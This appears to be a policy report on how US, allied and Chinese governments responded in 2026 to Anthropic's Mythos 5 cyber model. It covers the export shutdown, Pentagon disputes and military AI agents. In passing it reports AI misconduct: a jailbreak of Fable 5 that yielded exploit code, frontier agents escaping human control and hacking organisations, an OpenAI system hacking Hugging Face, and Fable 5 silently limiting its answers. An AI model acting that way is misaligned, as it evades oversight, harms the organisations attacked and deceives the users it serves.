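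Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes one way to reach defenders outside Glasswing. Security companies build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. The product returns a patch or a warning, and its users cannot ask the model for anything else. A small hospital could benefit without a place in Glasswing, though it would still need someone to install the fix.

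These arguments justify starting with the makers of widely used software, but they do not explain why one company should choose those makers. Anthropic partly conceded this in April, when it suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be best placed to do such work. Six months later, security teams were still applying to Anthropic for access to its strongest models.

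## How the US government responded to Mythos

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The administration had spent almost a year and a half removing rules on AI before the letter, and the department lifted its restrictions 18 days later. Officials improvised much of their response to Mythos, but one change lasted into the autumn. The government began to expect early access to the strongest models and a say in who used them first.

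### From hands off to a voluntary review

In May 2025 the Commerce Department justified dropping the Biden administration's AI export rule by saying that it would have "stifled American innovation", as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. That December, Trump issued an order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

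Anthropic announced Mythos Preview four months later. Companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and officials met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. Some in the administration began to talk about licensing. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), Kevin Hassett, the president's senior economic adviser, wanted developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with new medicines. The White House also reportedly delayed Anthropic's plan to give more firms access to Mythos, partly because officials worried about a shortage of computing power.

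By 21 May the White House had drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes it as a scaled-back version of the May draft, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two as nearly identical.

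Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses secret tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which had been Project Glasswing's bottleneck.

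Developers would take part voluntarily, and the order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. It provided no new money, so budget officials were to look for existing grant programmes that could help.

The timing and contents of the order suggest that it was a response to Mythos, though the order does not mention Mythos by name. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had been working with the government on this approach for ten weeks, which means the work began around 21 April, two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic had already been letting American agencies test models before release for nearly two years, but the NSA's power to classify models and the government's role in choosing the first users were new.

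### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 went on sale a week after Trump signed the order. Security researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a scramble of about 24 hours that ended with a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

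The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

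Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others could repeat its test, and the government did not publish its own evidence. If the result is right, the ban did little to keep this ability from China, because a Chinese model already had it.

Officials gave more than one reason for acting. Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an anonymous senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem and said the government had lost trust in the company. Both reasons may be true, but the risk of foreign misuse would be just as great with a model from a cooperative company.

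In a second letter on 26 June, the government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe this as the government barring a public release, while OpenAI called it a "short-term step" until the two sides worked out a regular procedure. The request came two weeks after the first letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI probably saw little practical difference between it and an order.

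The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

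Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first measure.

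### Export rules for a model that stayed in America

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Giving such knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. It had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, so in June it had a quick procedure ready, just as officials responding to Sputnik had used what was already prepared.

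The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

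The most serious objection is that using a model remotely is not an export. A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends text to a data centre and gets text back, but never receives the model. The Commerce Department had itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

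It was also unclear whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name such an item. The regulation on military intelligence covers particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown does accept that Mythos's reported capabilities gave a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services.

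On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on whether the shutdown was legal. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. Based on the published arguments, the government would probably have had trouble defending the order, especially over remote access, but a lawsuit takes months and the directive had cut off access within an afternoon.

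### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of an older dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of that dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law had not been written for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

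On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March.

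The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the Pentagon had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. The judge noted that the government was at that time discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive settings. A month later, in a separate case about a different rule, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing some tasks. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

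The designation came more than a month before Mythos was announced, so Mythos cannot have caused it. The quarrel may still help explain the shutdown in June. Officials used an unprecedented order against Anthropic over a weakness that other companies' models apparently shared, gave the company few details, and afterwards complained about trust. OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part.

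Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon does not explain why officials were worried about such models at all. The order came from the Commerce Department, which had been working with Anthropic on the executive order all spring, and the warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI had no such quarrel, yet it also had to hold back a model. The two companies were treated differently partly because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. The quarrel probably also made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic's assurances and more willing to coerce the company.

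### A secret framework and a "morally binding" promise

In July the White House went further than the June order suggested. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. The clearinghouse opened the same week, about two weeks late.

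The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline but would not reveal its contents. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the administration also refused to say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. Members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". By September, groups on the left and right were jointly asking the administration to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the large developers, who had seen the rules, over developers of open models, most of whom had not.

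On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and issued another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, admit independent auditors, and have a committee of board members review their controls. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

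Mythos contributed only indirectly to this agreement. Duball traces the new concern about safety to an incident in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to the developers' own calls for a slower pace.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

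### A new strategy or a run of reactions?

The government's response looks improvised. Within three months, officials discussed compulsory licensing, chose a voluntary system, banned two products and withdrew the ban. By September they were praising companies for policing themselves. A more charitable reading of the worst reversal is that officials did not yet have a procedure for such cases. The June order had given agencies 60 days to design one for dangerous models, and the Amazon report arrived about ten days into that period.

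Some changes persisted, including two small organisational ones, the clearinghouse and the NSA's testing role. From June onwards, the government also repeatedly backed the idea that it should see the strongest models early and help choose their first users. The order included this idea, OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.6, and the White House reportedly pressed it further in July. Because the administration had campaigned against AI rules, Mythos is a more convincing cause of this shift than it would be if the administration had wanted such powers all along.

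Whether this amounts to a new strategy depends on what would happen if a developer refused to show anyone a covered model before releasing it. The framework would be little more than a request if the company could release the model anyway. But if officials would respond with another export letter, the United States has compulsory licensing in practice, regardless of the wording of the June order. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case because the framework is secret.

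### Four proposals for the next case

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, so that officials could choose a remedy short of a worldwide shutdown. The agency would apply the same procedure to every developer and seek agreements with allies to recognise each other's reviews. Critics would expect the industry to capture such an agency, or presidents to use it against companies they disliked. Rasser replies that the June shutdown was already a case of capture, because the government shut down one company's product after another company made an unverified claim that led it to act.

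His reply is a good argument against the present system, but it does not show that a new agency would resist pressure any better. That would depend on details such as who could dismiss the agency's head. Anthropic also favours a law that would let the government block unsafe releases under clear and fair rules, but it has warned that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If an agency required proof of full resistance, as Hassett's comparison with medicines might imply, it could end up approving no models.

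Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start with voluntary reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. They consider CAISI the government's best source of AI expertise and the agency most likely to keep developers cooperating. Voluntary reviews could also begin at once, while they thought Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026. The June order instead gave the central decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to the standards institute that houses CAISI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that security agencies prefer secrecy and central control and have little experience regulating domestic companies.

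Voluntary review is weak because companies can withhold what they find, and an executive who saw what happened to Anthropic might hesitate to report a dangerous ability in a new model. CAISI also lacks the staff to test many models, and open-weight models are especially hard to approve because users can remove their safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want CAISI to develop tests for open models before a crisis, so that officials have an alternative to banning those models.

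A threat fusion centre would bring intelligence agencies, civilian officials and developers together to share warnings about dangerous models and attacks. American states set up similar centres for police and intelligence agencies after the attacks of September 2001. In June such a centre could have tried Amazon's technique on several other models and told Lutnick within a day or so whether Fable 5 was unusual. The clearinghouse already does something like this for software flaws. But the centre could only advise, and it would depend on companies to be truthful about themselves and their competitors.

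The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks would mostly leave the companies alone. They regard many of the feared dangers as hypothetical and think regulation would slow American firms in their competition with China. But Sacks has conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos are "more on the real side". The events of June suggest a practical problem with this position. The administration largely shared it, and when officials received a warning they felt unable to ignore, the only tool they had ready was a ban.

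## New commands and cyber strategy in the US armed forces

In the second half of 2026 the Pentagon announced a new command for drones, prepared a cyber strategy, renamed its AI office and said it would require AI training for its cybersecurity staff. These changes had little to do with Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April. The new command is mainly a response to cheap drones, and officials had planned most of the cyber reforms before then. Frontier AI probably had more influence on smaller changes, such as the AI agents that Army Cyber Command is training to defend its networks.

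| Change | Level of response | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI office becomes the Super Intelligence Office | Public statement | The same programmes, no new legal powers |
| Cash awards for cyber troops | Money | An approved policy, up to $2,500 each |
| Project Griffin, AI agents to defend Army networks | Money | Two companies chosen from over 100 submissions |
| Task Force Lexington, which builds agents for Army Cyber Command | Organisation | Nearly a dozen people under a colonel at first |
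| Cybercom 2.0, an overhaul of the cyber forces | Organisation | Formal approval and existing law |
| AI training for all cybersecurity roles | Organisation | An official's announcement |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Organisation, still planned | Two appointed leaders and a timetable, but no law yet |
| Cyber strategy | Strategy | Months of drafting and an expected action plan |

### A command for cheap drones

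Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from all the services in one region or for one kind of task, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", such as powers over equipment purchases that the Army, the Navy and the other services normally hold. Each service would set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

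An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines for the plans in the speech, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planners had until 4 December to send instructions to the forces and tell the services to create career fields for robotics. They have until 31 December to consult Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January to send President Trump their choice of commander. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

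Creating a new combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The headquarters could then start work, but a later secretary could revoke those powers. Vincent's account of the memo does not mention a budget.

The memo also gives a reason for the command, and because it is an internal document it is better evidence than the speech. The command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win the "cost exchange", which compares the price of a weapon with the price of what it destroys. Hegseth had made the same argument at Quantico. He named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger French army in armour, and compared their longbows to cheap drones. (Vincent points out that France won the war.)

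The war in Ukraine is therefore a much more likely cause than any frontier model. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, explains how Ukrainian drones get past Russian jamming. A pilot flies the drone by radio until it nears the jammers, then hands control to an image-recognition model. The model tracks the target from one camera frame to the next, so the drone can steer itself without a radio signal. Expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s, but companies can now mass-produce drones that use it. The model is small enough to fit inside the drone and has little in common with Mythos. This case fits well with Fravel's theory that states learn from the latest war involving a great power.

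Project Agincourt is led by Owen West and Max Strasiser. West, a former Marine and energy trader, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Strasiser is an enlisted Navy SEAL who led the development of uncrewed systems. Neither is a general, and both report directly to Hegseth. This arrangement resembles Posen's account of military change, in which a civilian leader relies on mavericks to push the services. Rosen would expect the two men to fail unless younger specialists can rise to high rank, so the instruction about robotics careers may matter more than the headquarters. That instruction could also help overcome the kind of resistance that stopped the X-47B carrier drone.

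### Cyber reforms that began before Mythos

On 7 August Hegseth announced "Cybercom 2.0" and called it the largest transformation of US Cyber Command in more than 16 years. *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that he promised to replace an outdated system for managing talent and to promote people on merit.

The Pentagon had already released this plan in November 2025. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon releases ‘revised’ plan to boost cyber talent, ‘domain mastery’* (2025) describes it as a revised version of a Biden-era initiative. The plan brings Cyber Command closer to the services' recruiting and training, and creates three new organisations. In January 2026, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy told a Senate subcommittee that it was the most significant transformation in the command's history (*Written Testimony of the Honorable Katherine E.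 Sutton*). According to a summary published by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the reform combines the commander's existing legal powers with those of the services. This is a real organisational change, but Mythos cannot have caused it, because the plan was released five months earlier.

A shortage of people explains the reform better. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Cyber Command has struggled to produce enough forces for its existing missions, and that this has led to calls for a separate cyber force. In September, Sutton still said of commanders' requests for cyber operations that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have", as Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief*.

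The cyber strategy also has earlier origins. In early September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that the Pentagon was about to release its first overall cyber strategy since 2023, which officials had originally promised for the summer. Otto's account of Sutton's 22 September speech does not mention a published strategy, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the new date.

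Officials had said beforehand that the strategy would make cyber operations part of every kind of warfare, seek an advantage over adversaries and reorganise the cyber forces. For example, planners would prepare an attack on an enemy's computers or communications together with the airstrikes, instead of treating it as a separate specialist activity. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. The strategy will change doctrine if the services rewrite their war plans and exercises to match it. Part of it would continue existing policy, since under the 2023 strategy the forces were already supposed to confront hackers close to where the hackers operate.

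The emphasis on attack came from a seven-page strategy that the White House published on 6 March, a month before the Mythos announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) lists promoting AI innovation among the strategy's six priorities. Sutton said in April that the document gave "pretty consistent guidance of where we need to go", according to The Record. She also planned to work out what the broader national security and defence strategies meant for cyber operations. The Pentagon had released the defence strategy on 23 January, as Seapower's *War Department Releases New Defense Strategy* (2026) reports.

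Recent fighting is another rival explanation. CyberScoop's *DOD wants to integrate cyber in all operations* quotes Sutton as saying that recent conflicts underlined the importance of cyber operations. Officials cite Venezuela and Iran as examples of the integration they want. The evidence from Venezuela is weaker than it sounds. Trump said a cyberattack caused power cuts during the operation to seize Nicolás Maduro, but Otto notes that experts thought the physical attacks alone could explain them.

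Mythos may have had more effect on the strategy's treatment of AI. In June Sutton said the strategy would set a "clear and specific vision" for AI, and Breaking Defense's *DoD cyber strategy will set a ‘clear and specific vision’ for AI* (2026) reports that she wanted to coordinate its adoption across several Pentagon offices. By late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers.

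Cyber Command had similar plans in the spring. Its chief AI officer told Axios, in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), that the command would test and use the strongest models regardless of politics or even country of origin. It was building systems that could switch between models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download, a practical precaution while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic complicated access to that company's models. These public statements show that officials took frontier models seriously, but the officials also wanted support for cyber reform, and the statements do not show that Mythos changed anyone's plan.

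### AI agents on the Army's networks

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April. It builds AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to do jobs that soldiers and civilians now do on the Army's networks. It started with a few roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had planned an all-agent version of a Cyber Protection Team, the kind of unit that defends military networks, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

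The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. Human operators check their work, retrain them and gradually let them onto the Army's real network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the task force treats each agent like a new human operator with limited permissions, and loosens the limits as the agent improves. He said none had "strayed" so far. Earlier in the year, agents from frontier developers had escaped human control and hacked other organisations.

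Of all the changes, the task force depends most directly on recent progress in AI. It is hard to attribute to Mythos, because it began in April, the same month as the Mythos announcement, and an army seldom designs a new unit in three weeks. Army officials said adversaries were already using AI against the United States and that the technology was too powerful to ignore. Mythos may have strengthened that argument, and it probably helped the task force to grow.

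By mid-October the Army had also chosen, but not yet named, two companies for Project Griffin, a larger set of agents to defend its networks. It narrowed more than 100 submissions to ten before choosing the two. A separate unit, Task Force Secure, will run the agents.

In November, Mark Gorak, an official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, announced that AI would be "a fundamental requirement in training" for every cybersecurity role, of which the Pentagon now defines 79. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, connects the change to adversaries' use of AI to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which is close to what Mythos demonstrated. But Gorak also said he was short of 24,000 people in a workforce of about 240,000, which is a good reason to train staff to use AI regardless of what adversaries do.

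Gorak also wants to hire people for their skills rather than their qualifications. Applicants would complete tasks on a practice network within a time limit so tight that they would need AI to finish. If the Pentagon does this, it will change who joins the cyber forces, which would affect those forces more than the new cash awards. *Colby approves Pentagon policy for ‘cyber operations-peculiar’ monetary awards* (Harper, 2026) describes these awards, which pay troops up to $2,500 for inventions and other technical achievements in cyber operations.

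### A new name for the AI office

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn. Trump's order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the new name did not mean that the office had such a system. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said that its programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

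Politics best explains the name. The more important change at the office concerned Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and for combining intelligence. Use of Maven and spending on it rose quickly in 2026, largely because Pentagon leaders had ordered the office to make it a formal programme of record, a status that gives a system a more secure place in the budget.

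The office removed the names of all but its two top officials when it redesigned its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Maven's programme director had left and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the programme. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that the person in charge of Maven "isn't a minor detail". A renamed office with empty senior posts could easily do less than it did under its old name.

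### "The wrong race"

Several officials think the armed forces' way of fighting has fallen behind the technology. Sutton argued at a conference in Baltimore that cyberspace could no longer be "a separate operational silo", according to AFCEA's *Cyber Talent a Priority for the Department of War* (2026). General Randall Reed, who leads the command that moves American troops and supplies, warned in September that predictable supply routes had become vulnerable to enemies with AI, and suggested using AI to make the routes less predictable.

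Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a cyber strategist at the NSA, offer a more detailed criticism. They think militaries that hurry to deploy AI are running "the wrong race" and should seek what they call analytic superiority, the ability to collect data, build models from it and use them in military systems while preventing an enemy from doing the same.

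Grossman and Goldman argue that many AI projects fail because the data are poor, the model never leaves the laboratory, or nobody has trained its intended users. The risk is greater in the armed forces, where one unit runs the computers, another builds the models and a third uses them, often with little contact. Grossman and Goldman want leaders at every level to decide which uses of AI should get data and computing power first. They also want the people who use a model to develop tactics for it and decide how much it may do without a human.

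Radar helped British air defence in the Second World War, but so did a simple rule for plotting a fighter's course towards a bomber, which raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the bomber's altitude was known. By comparison, Task Force Lexington is still at an early stage, because it has given its agents the roles of an existing human team, much as Germany gave its early radar the role of human observers. This is a sensible way to begin, since experienced operators can check work they already know how to do.

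Grossman and Goldman also doubt that the military needs the newest models. They mention Mythos only to point out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same software flaws. They are right to caution officials who want every model, but their example is about finding flaws, and Mythos improved most at writing exploits.

Their own explanation of why AI became so good at programming suggests that cyber operations may be an exception. Developers have huge amounts of code to train on, and a computer can quickly check whether a program works. Good data is much scarcer in other kinds of warfare, and an army may not learn whether a model's advice was right until it has fought a battle.

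## How allied governments and China responded in 2026

American officials could ask Anthropic or OpenAI directly for access to new models, but most other governments had little say. In June 2026, those governments learned that Washington could force a developer to switch off its newest models worldwide. Allied governments responded to the new capabilities mainly with warnings and advice. China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, but Chinese companies kept publishing strong models through the summer.

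### A warning to company boards

On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. They urged firms to disconnect systems that do not need outside access, install patches faster, replace software its makers no longer support, limit who can reach critical systems, rehearse for a break-in, and use AI in their own defence.

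The agencies admitted that these steps were not new, but said AI had made them urgent by shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is first used in an attack. Mythos had demonstrated this danger in April, though the agencies did not name it. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) quotes the Financial Times' complaint that the agencies had not made clear "what western governments themselves are doing". The complaint is fair, since the warning included no money, deadlines or legal duties. The warning also came at an awkward time, because the agencies were recommending AI for defence while the US government's order still kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

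Singapore had acted earlier. By early May, its Cyber Security Agency had formally asked all critical infrastructure operators to have their boards reassess their defences, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Britain had an advantage because it had founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, before Mythos. The institute had early access to Mythos Preview, so British officials could judge the model from their own tests. It also tests Chinese models. In July, AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reported the institute's finding that users could get round DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards by asking again. But the institute only tests models, and whether a British company could use Mythos to repair its software still depended mostly on Anthropic.

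### Plans for independent computing

The June shutdown gave allies a stronger reason to want their own AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, former Pentagon official Matthew Ferren writes that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders about the danger of relying on American models. Ferren adds that Anthropic had also damaged trust, and had to apologise after users learned that Fable 5 was silently limiting its answers to people suspected of trying to copy the model.

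Allied governments were already planning to spend money on AI independence before Mythos. Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in its 2024 budget. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train frontier models. That July, Britain promised to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, as part of a plan worth up to £2 billion. The shutdown can therefore explain only later additions to these plans. Carney's warning is not enough to show that plans changed, because a government would also have to add money or bring forward a deadline.

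To replace Fable 5, a country with its own computing centre also needs a comparable model to run on it. The most readily available substitutes were Chinese. During the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), could match models such as Opus 4.8 on long tasks. The American government cannot switch off a model that customers abroad have already downloaded. The shutdown therefore probably helped the Chinese developers whose progress worried American officials, although a foreign government might hesitate to build its defences on a Chinese model.

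### China and the model it could not get

Anthropic does not offer its models in China and gave no Chinese organisation early access to Mythos. The journalist Laurie Chen wrote in May that this lack of access had raised concerns about attacks on Chinese software and banks. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and the company refused, according to a New York Times report summarised in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*.

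Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible weapon, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. They drafted possible reprisals, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Part of their distrust came from the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants to keep advanced chips out of China and has called its ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

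In May, scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked think tank, cited Mythos as an example of why managing AI risks had become a global problem. In June, Li (2026), also at CICIR, warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that such breakthroughs, and the concentration of power in a few technology companies, might intensify geopolitical competition.

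The PLA's response will take longer to judge, since it needed 22 months after the Gulf War to produce a new guideline.

China's developers were not far behind American ones, according to estimates that Geopolitechs collected in early May. Amodei put Chinese models six to twelve months behind Mythos, and CAISI, the US government's testing office, judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about eight months behind the best American models. The best American model scored 79.2 per cent on a common test of software repairs and the best Chinese one scored 78.8, but American models kept a larger lead on expert-level tasks. In June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

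This raised the question of whether a Chinese company should publish the weights of such a model, since nobody could recall them. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Yet Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI at the World AI Conference that month, and Chinese laboratory leaders said the government was not pressing them to close their models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cautions that this consensus on open models may be weaker than the laboratories think.

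ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses three possible policies: free publication, a Chinese version of Project Glasswing, and nationalisation. AI Under Heaven argues that both openness and secrecy serve China's interests, so Beijing need not choose one for every model. It could let companies publish most models and hold back the few with dangerous abilities. Such a rule would be the best evidence that Mythos-level abilities had changed Chinese strategy, because publication has won Chinese companies users around the world. During the summer, Z.ai and Moonshot published models close to the American frontier.

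### Superiority or wide use?

American policy towards China depends heavily on beliefs about what Beijing wants. Some Americans believe Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts in nearly every field, and hopes to gain general superiority from it. Others think China's leaders mainly want to spread AI through the economy. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed some specialists who lean towards the first view and some who lean towards the second.

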